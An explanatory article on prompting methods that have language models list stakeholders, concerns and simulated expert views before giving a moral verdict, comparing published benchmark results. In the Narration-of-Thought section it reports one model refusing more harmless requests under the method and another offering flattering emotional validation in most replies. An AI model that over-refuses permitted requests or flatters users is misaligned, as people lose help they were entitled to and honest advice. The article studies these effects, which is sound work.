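# Structured multi-stakeholder deliberation for moral judgements by language models

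## What the procedure asks of a model, and where its steps come from

Structured multi-stakeholder deliberation is a method for getting a moral judgement from a language model by having it follow a fixed series of steps. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by predicting one small piece of text after another. Users steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. A model given only a moral question will often answer immediately and attach a few reasons. Under the procedure, it must first list everyone the decision affects, then what each of them cares about, then write down what relevant experts would say, and only then combine all this into one judgement or recommendation, called the verdict.

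The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning, called a trace, step by step before it answers. This alone does not seem to be enough for moral dilemmas. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) describe two faults in the resulting traces. In stakeholder collapse, the model names at most one party with a stake in the outcome. In uncertainty suppression, it commits to an action without mentioning anything unknown. A fixed list of steps should make both faults rarer, since the model has to write something under each heading. What it writes may still be poor, though, and a fuller trace does not necessarily lead to a better verdict.

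### The four steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| List the stakeholders | The question, the known facts and the options | The people, groups and other beings whose interests the decision affects |
| List their concerns | The facts and the list of stakeholders | What each stakeholder stands to gain, lose or have violated |
| Project expert views | The question, the options and usually the concerns | An opinion, with reasons, from each simulated expert |
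| Combine | The concerns and the expert opinions | One verdict |

A simulated expert is a language model instructed to answer as a given kind of expert would. The written description that tells the model whose viewpoint to adopt is called a persona, and its wording affects the answers. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion system for science and engineering students. In pilot sessions, a bare instruction to take a deontological view (one that judges acts by duties and rules) often produced vague or complicated answers. The answers became more distinct once each persona had an age, a field of study, a writing style and a ranking of values.

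Some systems run all four steps in a single trace, while others call the model separately for each persona. In both designs, mistakes in one step affect later steps. If the model leaves a party off the list of stakeholders, it will write down no concerns for that party, and the party will be considered later only if a simulated expert happens to mention it.

### A records error at a clinic

In an invented case, the manager of a clinic learns that a change of software some years ago put some patients' allergy notes in other patients' files. Staff have since corrected the files. A check found no sign that anyone had received the wrong treatment, though it could not cover patients who had left. The manager asks a model whether to tell every patient, only those whose files may have been wrong, or no one.

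The patients whose files may have been wrong are easy to list. It takes more thought to include those who have since moved away, the relatives of any who have died, the patients whose files were untouched but who would hear the news, the staff who carried out the transfer, and the people who will depend on the clinic next year.

Their interests can conflict, even within one group. A patient whose file was wrong has an interest in checking whether the mistake affected her care, and in knowing what happened to her records even if it did not. She also has an interest in not being frightened needlessly. Patients with correct files want a clinic they can trust, and they want its staff to treat people rather than spend two weeks answering worried calls. The staff have an interest in fair treatment, and blaming them publicly for a software fault would be unfair. Future patients benefit if people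 at the clinic report errors.

Among the experts, a patient-safety specialist might say that telling patients is one way for a clinic to find harm that its own checks missed. A health lawyer would want to know whether the law requires the clinic to tell them, which would rule out silence. A family doctor might warn that a letter to everyone will lead some people to distrust correct allergy notes. A medical ethicist might hold that patients are entitled to hear about errors in their care, even harmless ones.

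The model might conclude from this that the clinic should tell current and former patients whose files may have been wrong, offer each of them a check, and answer openly if anyone else asks. But the lists don't show how much weight to give each item, so someone who gave more weight to the other patients' trust could start from the same lists and decide to tell everyone.

### Stakeholder analysis

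Managers have listed affected parties for decades. *Strategic Management* (Freeman, 1984) brought the idea to a wide audience and traced the word "stakeholder" to work at the Stanford Research Institute in the early 1960s. It defines a stakeholder as any person or group that can help or hinder an organisation in reaching its purpose, or that is affected when the organisation does so.

Freeman counted those who can help or hinder a business as stakeholders for strategic rather than ethical reasons. He wanted managers to plan for anyone able to disrupt the business, and he accepted that some corporations would therefore have to list terrorist groups. For a moral judgement, the list should include only those whose interests the decision affects. The manager has a reason to be careful if a regulator could fine the clinic, but staying silent about the error does not wrong the regulator in the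 way it may wrong a patient.

Freeman's technique starts from a map of broad categories such as customers, owners and government. The analyst then replaces each category with specific groups and records each group's stake. Freeman complained that most attempts stopped at the broad map. In his example of a large, disguised company, one set of customers bought a lot of the product and wanted it improved, while another bought very little but had no substitute for it. A single entry for "customers" would have hidden this difference, just as a single entry for "patients" would at the clinic. He also pointed out that one person can hold several roles. An employee may also be a customer, a shareholder and a union member, and a nurse at the clinic may be registered there as a patient.

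Freeman thought the most difficult problem was that such an analysis records the perceptions of the people who carry it out. He wanted them to test it against interviews, surveys and the public record. He thought the exercise would at least reveal what managers believed about each group. The same caution applies when a model fills in the concerns of former patients, because its list is a guess, though perhaps a good one, until somebody asks them.

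The map also doesn't determine what to do. Freeman set out several aims that a firm could adopt once it had a map, including maximizing the total benefit to all stakeholders and improving the position of whichever stakeholder is worst off. At the clinic, those two aims could easily lead to different letters. In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Freeman (2004) remarked that nobody had ever taken this typology seriously and conceded that his earlier book had put too much faith in analysis. Management practice therefore offers a good deal of guidance on identifying the parties but relatively little on how to weigh them.

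### How students learn the first step

Seo and colleagues' system shows how teachers now teach students to list stakeholders. It is adapted from Judgment Call, a workshop game in which technology teams look for ethical problems in a product. Students first name those the product is likely to affect, and the system sorts them into direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. IoF2020's *Game Rules*, written for a similar exercise on farm technology, define these categories. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology, and they include engineers, hackers and livestock as well as ordinary users. Indirect stakeholders, such as users' families, feel its effects without interacting with it. Excluded stakeholders cannot use it, for physical, cognitive, social or other reasons.

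A hurried list of stakeholders tends to miss the excluded. At the clinic, if "tell everyone" means posting a letter, the excluded would include patients who cannot read the local language and those who have moved and will not receive the letter.

Seo and colleagues tried the system on 45 undergraduates in 15 groups of three. Each group talked with three personas run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while another agent managed turns and wrote summaries. They discussed a fictional contact lens that records what its wearer sees. One student at first thought "stakeholder" meant everyone the lens affected indirectly, and said the idea became clearer when a persona suggested a pedestrian walking down the street. After the session, the students scored higher on questionnaire measures of noticing ethical issues (Cohen's d of 1.43, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large) and reasoning through consequences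 (1.28). They said that listing stakeholders and writing reviews from assigned viewpoints widened their view the most.

These gains are large, but the students rated themselves immediately after the session. All of them had used the system, so an hour of structured discussion without simulated participants might have produced gains as large. The students also rated their human partners above all three personas for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence, and complained that the personas agreed with nearly everything.

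One detail of the design recalls Freeman's warning. The facilitating agent is prompted to note how the product relates to each stakeholder it records, and to make up a connection if the student gave none, so the finished summary can contain connections that nobody in the group proposed.

### The ethical matrix

Ben Mepham, a bioethicist at the University of Nottingham, introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 for people with little training in philosophy who had to judge new food and farming technologies. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a table with a row for each affected party and a column for each of three principles: respect for wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. Wellbeing stands for utilitarianism, autonomy for the Kantian demand to treat others as ends in themselves, and fairness for John Rawls's account of justice. Each cell states what respecting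 one principle would mean for one party.

Their example is a hormone that raises cows' milk yield. The rows are dairy farmers, consumers, dairy cows and the wider living environment. Under autonomy, the cells list freedom to manage their farms for the farmers, informed choice of food for consumers, and freedom of behaviour for the cows.

The principles are prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a stronger consideration overrides it in the case at hand. Mepham took this notion from the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A party gets its own row if people claim moral standing for it in its own right and the technology affects it differently from the parties in the other rows. Users have generally kept to four rows because each extra one adds three cells to think about, according to the Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019). A model could fill forty rows in seconds,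 but people would still need the stamina to read them. When researchers used the matrix to study the future of Norwegian fisheries, talks with fishermen, consumers and others led them to use seven rows, including one for future generations, and to replace autonomy and fairness with dignity and justice.

Gaps are easier to see in the grid than in a free list of concerns. A model that writes freely about the clinic may well list six concerns for the patients and none for the staff. With the grid, it also has to write something under fairness for the staff.

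Many users score the cells, for instance from −2 for a serious infringement to +2 for a large improvement. Mepham and colleagues permit this but call adding up the scores "a serious misuse" of the matrix. They argue that the numbers are only shorthand for "quite" and "very", and that the cells do not carry equal weight. A harm and a benefit of the same size do not necessarily cancel out, since many people think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Even if the scores were exact, an option could beat the status quo in the table and still be unacceptable compared with a third option that no one has entered.

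The Food Ethics Council likewise presents the matrix as an aid to deliberation, not a replacement for it. Critics consider its lack of a weighing method a weakness. Schroeder and Palmer, in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, judge it helpful for fact-finding but much less helpful for weighing the problems it uncovers. *An Ethical Framework for the Use of Horses in Competitive Sport* makes the same complaint but keeps the matrix to make sure that users have recognised every stakeholder. A developer who has a model turn a filled matrix into a verdict is automating a step that Mepham and colleagues deliberately left to human judgement.

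### Groups of experts

Collecting expert views has a separate history. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for questions that experts had to answer by judgement because data were scarce. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and do not learn who gave which answer. A coordinator summarises the answers, often with the reasons behind the unusual ones, and returns the summary to the experts, who may revise their answers. The process repeats for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the group by rank or personality alone, and the feedback still lets good arguments spread.

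Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq developed the nominal group technique, in which members meet but hold back discussion at first. *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) summarises its four steps. Members first write down ideas on their own. They then take turns reading them out while someone records each idea, without comment, where everyone can see it. Next, they discuss the ideas to make sure everyone understands them. Finally, they vote, and they may also rank the ideas. The paper models its own method on this technique, having one model write several expert answers and merge them.

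Silent writing and anonymous questionnaires protect independent judgement among people, who have different training and experience. Personas that run on one model all share the same training. Keeping their answers separate stops one persona from copying another, but it doesn't prevent errors that the model would make whichever persona it adopted.

The nearest human counterpart to the whole procedure is probably the clinical ethics committee. Many hospitals have one, typically made up of doctors and nurses together with an ethicist, a lawyer, a chaplain or a lay member. When a clinician or a family brings it a hard case, the committee establishes the facts, considers what the patient and others want, discusses the options and usually gives advice, which the treating team can reject. Such a committee could telephone a few former patients of the clinic and ask how they would feel about a letter,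 whereas a model working only from the manager's prompt has to imagine their answers.

### Interests and opinions

Stakeholder analysis and the ethical matrix collect interests, whereas the Delphi method and the nominal group technique collect opinions. An interest is a claim to be weighed. The former patient has something at stake in the clinic's decision even if she cannot argue for it or never hears of the error. An expert's opinion is evidence about what is right, and how much weight it deserves depends on the knowledge and reasoning behind it.

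Stakeholders' concerns and experts' opinions call for different treatment. More is at stake when three hundred patients share a concern than when one patient has it, but an argument repeated by three hundred simulated ethicists is still one argument. Showing that the lawyer has misread the statute is enough to reject the lawyer's opinion, whereas a patient's fear does not go away when it is shown to rest on a misunderstanding. A personal stake is also a reason to discount an expert, though it is the whole reason for listing a stakeholder. One person can be both, such as a nurse at the clinic who fears blame for the error and also knows better than anyone how doctors use allergy notes.

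Many systems blur the line between a stakeholder's interests and a moral judgement. In the review stage of Seo and colleagues' system, each participant writes as a randomly assigned stakeholder with an assigned value and stance. The simulated participants also keep personas built around ethical outlooks, such as care ethics or duty. A review by a passer-by may then express what a passer-by stands to lose or what a care ethicist thinks about it, and the reader cannot tell which. Cooper and Velásquez have agents who represent stakeholders vote to accept or reject a proposal. Such a vote can show whether a simulated party would tolerate the proposal, which is different from whether the proposal is right.

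The confusion can change a verdict. Suppose a system gives the former patient one vote and three simulated experts one vote each, and all three experts favour silence. She loses three to one because the system has treated her interest as a mistaken minority opinion instead of weighing it. The system can also make the opposite error and count her concern twice if a sympathetic expert restates it.

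Designers of these procedures disagree about how to carry out the steps. Some want a single model to work through a list of parties and consequences, some want a panel of simulated experts to judge, some want an explicit rule to combine the opinions, and some want the parties to argue until they agree. Others hold that nothing can replace asking real people. Much of the dispute depends on three factual questions: whether models find the parties and concerns that matter, whether simulated experts match real experts and err independently of one another, and whether the procedure improves the verdict or only the written reasoning.

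## First view: one model should work through a list of parties and consequences

The simplest method is to have a single model carry out all the steps in a fixed order. People who favour this think models already have the moral knowledge they need. For example, a model trained on advice columns, novels and codes of medical ethics has already learned that a patient may want to hear about a mistake in her file. On this view, models go wrong because they start to answer before considering who the decision affects, and an ordered list of questions prevents this.

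Both halves of the claim have some support. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 98.8% on 400 items from Moral Stories, a collection of everyday situations in which one action follows a social norm and another breaks it. Cooper and Velásquez found that four recent models, told only to think step by step, named at most one affected party in 15% to 31% of their traces. When told to list the parties, the same models named five or more on average. Only the prompt had changed, so the models must already have been able to identify more parties.

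The model should also list the parties before it gives a verdict. If the verdict comes first, the model is likely to write the list to defend it.

A single trace also takes little compute, and a reader can check it. If the clinic manager sees that the model left out former patients, she can add them and run the prompt again. Panels, votes and debates all take more compute, so they need to produce better results.

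### Skin-in-the-Game

*Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) is an early and unusually explicit statement of this view. The name comes from an argument by Nassim Taleb and Constantine Sandis that people choose more responsibly when they bear the results of their choices. Because a language model bears no such results, Sel and colleagues have it imagine being each person affected. They call this simulated accountability, and acknowledge that nobody actually holds the model to account.

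They start from a formula for the decision that the model should reach. In slightly simplified notation:

F(q) = arg max over a in A of E[ Agg( u₁(x), u₂(x), …, uₙ(x) ) ], with x drawn from S(q, a)

Here q is the question, A is the set of possible actions and a is one of them. S(q, a) is the model's estimate of which scenarios could follow action a and how probable each one is, and x is one such scenario. u₁(x) is the utility of x for the first of n stakeholders, meaning how good or bad it is from that stakeholder's point of view. The aggregation rule, Agg, combines the n utilities into one number. E averages that number over the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest average, which is the one the model should choose.

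In the clinic example, A contains the manager's three options. If the manager stays silent, one scenario is that nothing comes to light, and another is that a hospital elsewhere treats a former patient on the basis of a wrong allergy note. The choice of Agg can determine which option is chosen, just as the choice among Freeman's aims could. Under a simple sum, the mild alarm of several thousand patients could outweigh serious harm to one. Sel and colleagues mention a worst-off rule and a bargaining rule but adopt neither.

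They turn the formula into six prompts, which the model answers in order:

1. Stakeholder identification: list the stakeholders, including the main character, and imagine being the main character.
2. Motivation analysis: say why the main character acted and whether those motives fit social norms.
3. Consequence exploration: imagine all the possible consequences for each stakeholder.
4. Empathy exercise: take the place of each stakeholder in turn and say how strongly the action affects you.
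5. Risk assessment: give the best and worst possible outcomes and how likely each is.
6. Outcome summary: sum up the outcomes in the light of their likelihood.

The model then gives its judgement. Some of these prompts would add considerations to the clinic case. With the second, the model would consider whether the manager is thinking of staying silent to spare her patients or to spare herself, a question the ethical matrix has no cell for. With the fourth, the model might write as a former patient whose new doctor received a copy of the faulty file, and so notice that correcting the clinic's own records did not correct the copy.

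None of the six prompts contains an aggregation rule. In the experiments, Sel and colleagues split the list into nine questions, the last of which is whether the action is right or wrong for the "collective good" of all the stakeholders. That question doesn't specify how to weigh one stakeholder's loss against another's gain, so the model has to choose a rule itself, and its choice may vary each time. The model also writes prose rather than calculating utilities, and the formula mainly explains why Sel and colleagues chose these questions.

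Sel and colleagues also give a theorem on the error in the model's estimate. Suppose the model imagines n independent scenarios and averages their aggregate scores, which lie between 0 and a maximum of M. The probability that this average differs from the true expected score by M × D + t or more is at most σ²/(n × t²), where σ² is the variance of the scores and t is any positive margin. D measures how far the imagined scenarios differ from those that could really occur. It is the largest gap between the probability that the model gives to any set of scenarios and that set's true probability.

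Generating more scenarios reduces only the sampling error. If the model is wrong about how patients react to such letters, D stays the same however many reactions it generates. The model in the experiments also wrote one list of consequences rather than drawing independent samples. Still, one result is loosely consistent with the theorem. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, fell by 8% when it was prompted for some of the possible consequences instead of all of them.

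A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the aggregation is already correct. Sel and colleagues don't think this is a strong assumption, because they expect the scoring to be relatively easy once the scenarios are detailed enough. This seems wrong for a case like the clinic's, where the model would still have to weigh worried phone calls against missed allergies even if every one were fully described.

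### What the test scores show

The main test used 400 questions from Moral Scenarios, part of the large multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Each question describes two unrelated situations and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards as of 2020. For example, the narrator fakes a stomach ache to leave work early in the first situation and locks their sleeping parents' gun safe in the second. The four possible answers are both, only the first, only the second, and neither, so random guessing would score about 25%.

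| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Davinci | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42% | 78% | 38% | 38% |
| Step by step | 52% | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| Thought Experiment | 54% | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Skin-in-the-Game | 71% | 86% | 51% | 58% |

Thought Experiment is a method published by Xiao Ma and colleagues in 2023. The model first generates "what if" questions about the situation, for instance whether the narrator had a real reason to leave work. It then answers them, writes summaries of whether the narrator did wrong, picks the best one and judges. Like Skin-in-the-Game, the method spreads the reasoning over several turns, but it does not go through the parties one by one. Skin-in-the-Game beat it by 17 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 26 on GPT-4, so extra turns alone probably don't explain the gain.

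Sel and colleagues report a gain of "up to 70%", which is a relative figure and corresponds to GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 42% to 71%. GPT-4 scored six percentage points higher than it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a difference of about 24 questions out of 400.

Three small models, Ada, Babbage and Curie, scored between 19% and 28% under every method, about the same as guessing, but they could still find the parties. In a separate check, Sel and colleagues had models list the stakeholders in everyday social situations from the Social Chemistry 101 collection, and GPT-4 judged whether each list included all the labelled characters. The three small models passed in 90% to 91% of cases, and GPT-4 itself in 98%. This supports the claim that finding the parties, or at least those the text mentions, is not the hard part. It also suggests that a model can list everyone involved and still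 be poor at judging whether anyone did wrong.

To see which questions helped, Sel and colleagues added them in stages. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved at each stage, from 56% with the questions up to and including motives to 64% with the empathy exercise, 68% with the risk assessment, 69% with the summary and 71% with the final judgement. Adding questions did not always help GPT-4. With the questions up to motives it scored 66%, 12 points lower than with no method. It matched step-by-step reasoning only once the summary was added, and overtook it with the last question, about the collective good. On Moral Stories, GPT-4 scored highest with the questions up to motives (98%) and slightly lower with the full set (96%).

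Sel and colleagues also found that, when they asked for only the worst case or only the best case, asking about the situation as a whole gave higher accuracy than asking about each stakeholder separately, which fits poorly with a method built around parties. Accuracy was 62% against 59% for the worst case and 65% against 60% for the best case. Asking for both cases about the whole situation gave the full 71%.

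The exact wording seems to matter little, since ten reworded sets of prompts averaged 70.5%. But accuracy fell from 71% to 20% when Sel and colleagues put all the questions in a single prompt instead of asking them one at a time. That prompt ended by asking for one of the four answers, so the model may have picked a letter without working through the questions.

Human annotators sorted the remaining mistakes by type. The largest group, 31%, came from pessimism, where the model overestimated the chance of a bad outcome. In one case the narrator cut down trees intended for lumber, and the model raised the possibility that they were in a protected area. Another 28% came from unsupported assumptions. The model judged that a narrator who had lost their legs in Iraq was wrong to use a disabled parking space, on the grounds that someone else might need it. In 20%, the model judged a grey area as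 simply right or wrong, and the other 21% fitted none of these groups. Sel and colleagues report fewer errors overall than with the other methods, but a prompt that asks for every possible consequence could well encourage pessimism. At the clinic, it might list lawsuits and panics that nobody has reason to expect.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to real dilemmas. Most of the difficulty in a Moral Scenarios question may be keeping two stories apart. Sel and colleagues measured how often a model got the parts of a question right but the whole wrong, and the figure was 81% for step-by-step reasoning and 21% for their method. Some of the gain may therefore come from keeping better track of the two stories. The questions also concern acts that are clearly wrong or clearly not, so they seldom require the model to weigh one party against another. And the formula is for choosing an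 action, whereas the test asks the model to judge something a person has already done.

The models tested are also old. GPT-4's score on Moral Stories rose from 84% with the plain question to 96% with Skin-in-the-Game. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the same test in a different set-up, in which it reasoned in several steps, but this suggests that a better prompt could now raise scores very little. Skin-in-the-Game is best read as evidence that ordered questions helped the models of 2023 and 2024 with fairly simple moral judgements.

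### Narration-of-Thought

Cooper and Velásquez tested the idea on newer models and on questions with no agreed answer. Their single-model method, Narration-of-Thought, consists of one system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. The model writes five sections in the first person:

1. The protagonist: who is deciding, in what role, and what they know.
2. The stakeholders, and what each has at stake.
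3. The consequences of each available action for each stakeholder, at least two steps ahead.
4. What remains uncertain about each of these futures.
5. The decision, and why it is better than the alternatives.

This approach suits the clinic case better than Skin-in-the-Game does, because the manager has not yet acted and has several options to compare. Looking two steps ahead, the model would consider the patient opening the letter and then what she does next, such as asking her new doctor to check the allergy note. The fourth section would require the model to state that the clinic's check did not cover patients who had left.

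Cooper and Velásquez chose a story format because they think training data contains far more stories about people facing decisions than abstract moral arguments, so a model can continue a story more reliably. Their guess about the training data is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

They ran the prompt on 100 everyday moral dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas collection with four models: gpt-5.4-nano from OpenAI, claude-haiku-4-5 and claude-sonnet-4-6 from Anthropic, and grok-4-1-fast-reasoning from xAI. Each model answered each scenario 5 to 20 times, and another model counted the parties and the stated unknowns in every trace. Stakeholder collapse occurred in 15–31% of traces with a plain instruction to think step by step, and in at most 1.2% with the prompt. Uncertainty suppression fell from 50–72% to 1–24%, and most of the remaining cases came from the two Anthropic models.

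In one example, a project manager's most important team member falls seriously ill. The plain trace mentioned only the sick colleague. With the new prompt, the same model also considered the rest of the team, the manager's sponsor, the customers and the compliance staff, and it described its projections as scenarios rather than predictions.

Cooper and Velásquez tested the effect of each section by removing the sections one at a time, using claude-sonnet-4-6 and 30 scenarios. They report the results as Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random trace from one group scores higher than a random trace from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. It ranges from −1 to +1. Removing the stakeholder section lowered the number of parties (−0.41), removing the consequences section shortened the causal chains (−0.22), and removing the uncertainty section nearly eliminated the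 stated unknowns (−0.92). The effects on other measures were small.

The model writes more of whatever the prompt specifies, so the method is predictable, which is useful to a developer. Removing the protagonist section, the most story-like of the five, made hardly any difference, which casts some doubt on the explanation from stories.

The fault rates under the plain prompt are also somewhat uncertain. One day after the main experiment, Cooper and Velásquez reran that prompt on gpt-5.4-nano with 30 of the scenarios, and neither fault appeared. They suspect that the provider had updated the model, though with such a small sample, chance could also explain the result. Their figures for this model in the main experiment are inconsistent. The reported improvements imply that at least 30% of its plain traces showed stakeholder collapse and at least 72% showed uncertainty suppression, but an appendix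 gives rates of 14.6% and 50%. The faults may be less stable, and in newer models less common, than the main results suggest.

As a side effect, the Narration-of-Thought prompt made gpt-5.4-nano refuse more requests, both harmless and unsafe. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look dangerous, it refused 23.6%, compared with 13.6% under the plain prompt. On a set of 100 unsafe requests that it should refuse, it refused 68%, compared with 51%. The other three models showed no significant change. Listing everyone who could come to harm may make a model more inclined to expect harm, which may also explain the pessimistic errors in Skin-in-the-Game.

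DailyDilemmas has no answer key, so the main experiment measured only the traces. A small test of flattery examined the advice itself, but it used ten open-ended questions, which are too few to settle much. With the plain prompt, claude-haiku-4-5 offered the user emotional validation in 80% of its replies. With Narration-of-Thought, the rate fell to 30%, the same as in human replies, and the advice also became more indirect.

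### Is it only length?

Narration-of-Thought made the traces several times longer on most of the models. Longer traces have more room to mention parties and doubts, so a sceptic could argue that asking for more words would work as well as asking for the five sections.

Cooper and Velásquez answered this with a second comparison. They told the models to think step by step in detail, explore every relevant perspective and state their uncertainty before committing, and they set a generous length limit. The table gives the rates of the two faults under this longer prompt and Narration-of-Thought's advantage over it, measured in Cliff's delta.

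| Model | Stakeholder collapse | Uncertainty suppression | Advantage in parties named | Advantage in unknowns stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 3% | 14% | +0.90 | +0.93 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 1% | 0% | +0.79 | +0.13 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 1% | 4% | +0.88 | +0.65 |
| grok-4-1-fast-reasoning | 0% | 0% | +0.14 | −0.44 |

The longer prompt removed most of the failures. On the two Anthropic models, uncertainty suppression was even rarer with the longer prompt than with Narration-of-Thought, where the rate was still 20% to 25%. However, Cooper and Velásquez ran the longer prompt only once per scenario. The five sections kept a large advantage in the number of parties on three of the four models, but in stated unknowns on only two. On Grok, the longer prompt did better on stated unknowns.

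However, this comparison doesn't isolate length, because the longer prompt also briefly mentions perspectives and uncertainty, which are two of the five sections. A single sentence telling models what to consider removed most of the faults. This supports the basic idea that models fail because they overlook relevant considerations, but it counts somewhat against the view that the exact list of sections matters.

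Cooper and Velásquez also used regression to estimate how much of the improvement over the plain prompt remained after allowing for length. A good part remained on gpt-5.4-nano (+0.51 for parties and +0.77 for unknowns), some remained on Grok (+0.33 and +0.43), and almost none remained on either Anthropic model. They interpret this to mean that the Anthropic models already named parties and doubts at the same rate per line under the plain prompt, and that the new prompt only made their answers longer. The regression may be too strict, though, because describing what six people have at stake takes more words than describing what one has, so some of the extra length is part of the effect being measured.

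Automatic revision of the prompt offers better evidence against the pure length explanation. Over several rounds, a model reads a batch of traces with their scores, notes the prompt's faults and rewrites it. The best version asked for at least six parties, with one sharp sentence on each. Its traces were shorter than those from the original Narration-of-Thought prompt on all four models, yet they named more parties on three of them. On Grok, for example, the average rose from 5.0 to 7.8 parties.

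When Cooper and Velásquez started the same procedure from the plain prompt, it produced a short prompt with much the same advice but without the five sections. The model was told to identify those affected and what each could gain or lose, admit what is uncertain, weigh the considerations, and stay under 450 words. With this prompt, gpt-5.4-nano showed neither fault in 30 new scenarios and used fewer than half as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). It named 4.0 parties on average, against 5.5 with Narration-of-Thought. Naming more parties does not necessarily mean better reasoning, because a count weights the clinic's landlord the same as a patient with a wrong allergy note.

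### Comparison with other moral prompts

If a prompt works by directing the model's attention, it could also point the model to things other than parties. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) compared several kinds of moral prompt on four test sets with known answers, so its results concern the model's verdicts rather than its reasoning traces.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested six ways of reasoning on two small or mid-sized open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo. Stakeholder analysis did about as well as step-by-step reasoning, and both did worse than what the researchers call first-principles reasoning. They also paired four lists of human values with eight ethical theories. The best of the 32 pairs combined Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values with care ethics, which stresses empathy and duties within relationships.

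They then ran the winners on 12 open models. Compared with asking for a bare answer, letting the model reason freely first raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, the values and care ethics by 3.7, and first-principles reasoning by 7.3. Adding a moral theory therefore helped barely more than free reasoning. The gain from first principles did not depend on model size in any simple way. Averaged over the four test sets, it was about 11 points for Olmo-7B and about 4 for Olmo-32B. On one test set, Olmo-32B and one of the Qwen models did worse with first principles than with a bare answer.

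These results only partly support the first view. Ordered questions seem to improve verdicts, at least on tests like these, but some other questions worked better than those about stakeholders. Stakeholder analysis was not tested on the other ten models, so it might have done better there.

In the sample answers, models following the first-principles prompt set out the facts, named the values in conflict, and then stated which consideration had influenced them most and which least. Neither Skin-in-the-Game nor Narration-of-Thought explicitly requires that last step. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test it separately, so it may not be the source of the gain. It would still be useful to the clinic manager. The model might write that the chance of an undiscovered injury influenced it most and the staff's embarrassment least, and she could then disagree with that ranking even if she accepted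 every item on the list.

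## Second view: a panel of simulated experts should judge

Supporters of the second view would rather base the verdict on the opinions of several simulated experts. A single model that works through a list still has to weigh the items itself, and it may do so from one perspective without mentioning any others.

Do and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Is it ethical to eat meat?" They put it to ExpertPrompting, a method that Benfeng Xu and colleagues published in 2023. Guided by a few worked examples, the model first writes a description of the person best suited to answer, then answers as that person. It chose an ethicist, who simply answered that eating meat is unethical. A nutritionist and an environmental scientist, for example, could have addressed people's dietary needs and the effects of livestock farming on land and climate.

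A panel can widen coverage and show where its members disagree. Professions train people to look for different things, so a prompt that mentions a lawyer may draw out material on legal duties that a general prompt leaves unused. If three experts split over the clinic's letter, the manager learns that the question is open, which she would not learn from one confident answer.

The example proves less than it seems to, though. Do and colleagues fault the ethicist's answer for being one-sided and dismissing people who eat meat. But if eating meat is wrong, the ethicist was right, and including more views would only make that less clear. A nutritionist knows how hard it is to stay healthy without meat, which helps in estimating the burden of giving it up, but she has no special knowledge of how to weigh that burden against the interests of animals.

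### Multi-expert Prompting

Multi-expert Prompting, by Do and colleagues, extends ExpertPrompting to a group of experts and takes its sequence of steps from the nominal group technique. It dates from 2024 and ran on models that are now long out of date, but it specifies every step for combining several expert answers into one.

The model begins by naming three experts for the question, each with a one-sentence description. The prompt tells it to make them diverse and to keep their fields general. It then answers the question three times, once as each expert, without drawing on the other answers. Finally, it works through seven subtasks in a single trace:

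1. List the points on which more than half of the experts agree.
2. List the points on which they conflict, and who holds which position.
3. Resolve those conflicts.
4. List the points that only one expert raised.
5. Collect the agreed, resolved and unique points.
6. Write one combined answer from them.
7. Choose the most factual and useful answer from among the combined one and the three originals.

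All the experts count equally. The fourth subtask allows an opinion held by only one of them to enter the answer, which a plain vote would prevent. In one test question about a superstition, a folklore historian and a "superstition expert" said that it brings bad luck. An animal behaviourist said that it has no real effect, and the combined answer included this correct point.

The model would mostly deal with a moral disagreement in the third subtask, where it no longer answers as any of the experts. It resolves the conflict from its own knowledge and from the points on which most of them agree. This is reasonable when the experts disagree about a fact. But when they disagree about whether patients' trust matters more than their peace of mind, there may be no knowledge that settles it. The model then has to rely on the majority or on its own values, so it makes the judgement itself, with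 the panel supplying the arguments.

The clearest gain came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people, and models trained on what people write, to repeat popular misconceptions. Another model judged whether each answer was true. These are the results for ChatGPT, which at the time meant GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Method | True answers |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 68.05% |
| Several answers without personas, merged by the seven subtasks | 78.38% |
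| Several answers from one expert, merged by the seven subtasks | 80.54% |
| One answer from one expert (ExpertPrompting) | 80.66% |
| Three experts, merged by a bare instruction to combine them | 82.37% |
| Three experts, merged by the seven subtasks (Multi-expert Prompting) | 89.35% |

The panel beat ExpertPrompting, the best competing method, by almost nine points. Merging several answers from the same expert was no better than using a single answer, and merging answers from three different experts without the subtasks helped little. Most of the improvement appeared only when Do and colleagues combined different experts with the subtasks. Larger panels did worse, scoring 85.92% with five experts and 84.82% with ten, while two experts already reached 88.00%. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the panel scored 87.15% and the best alternative 81.88%.

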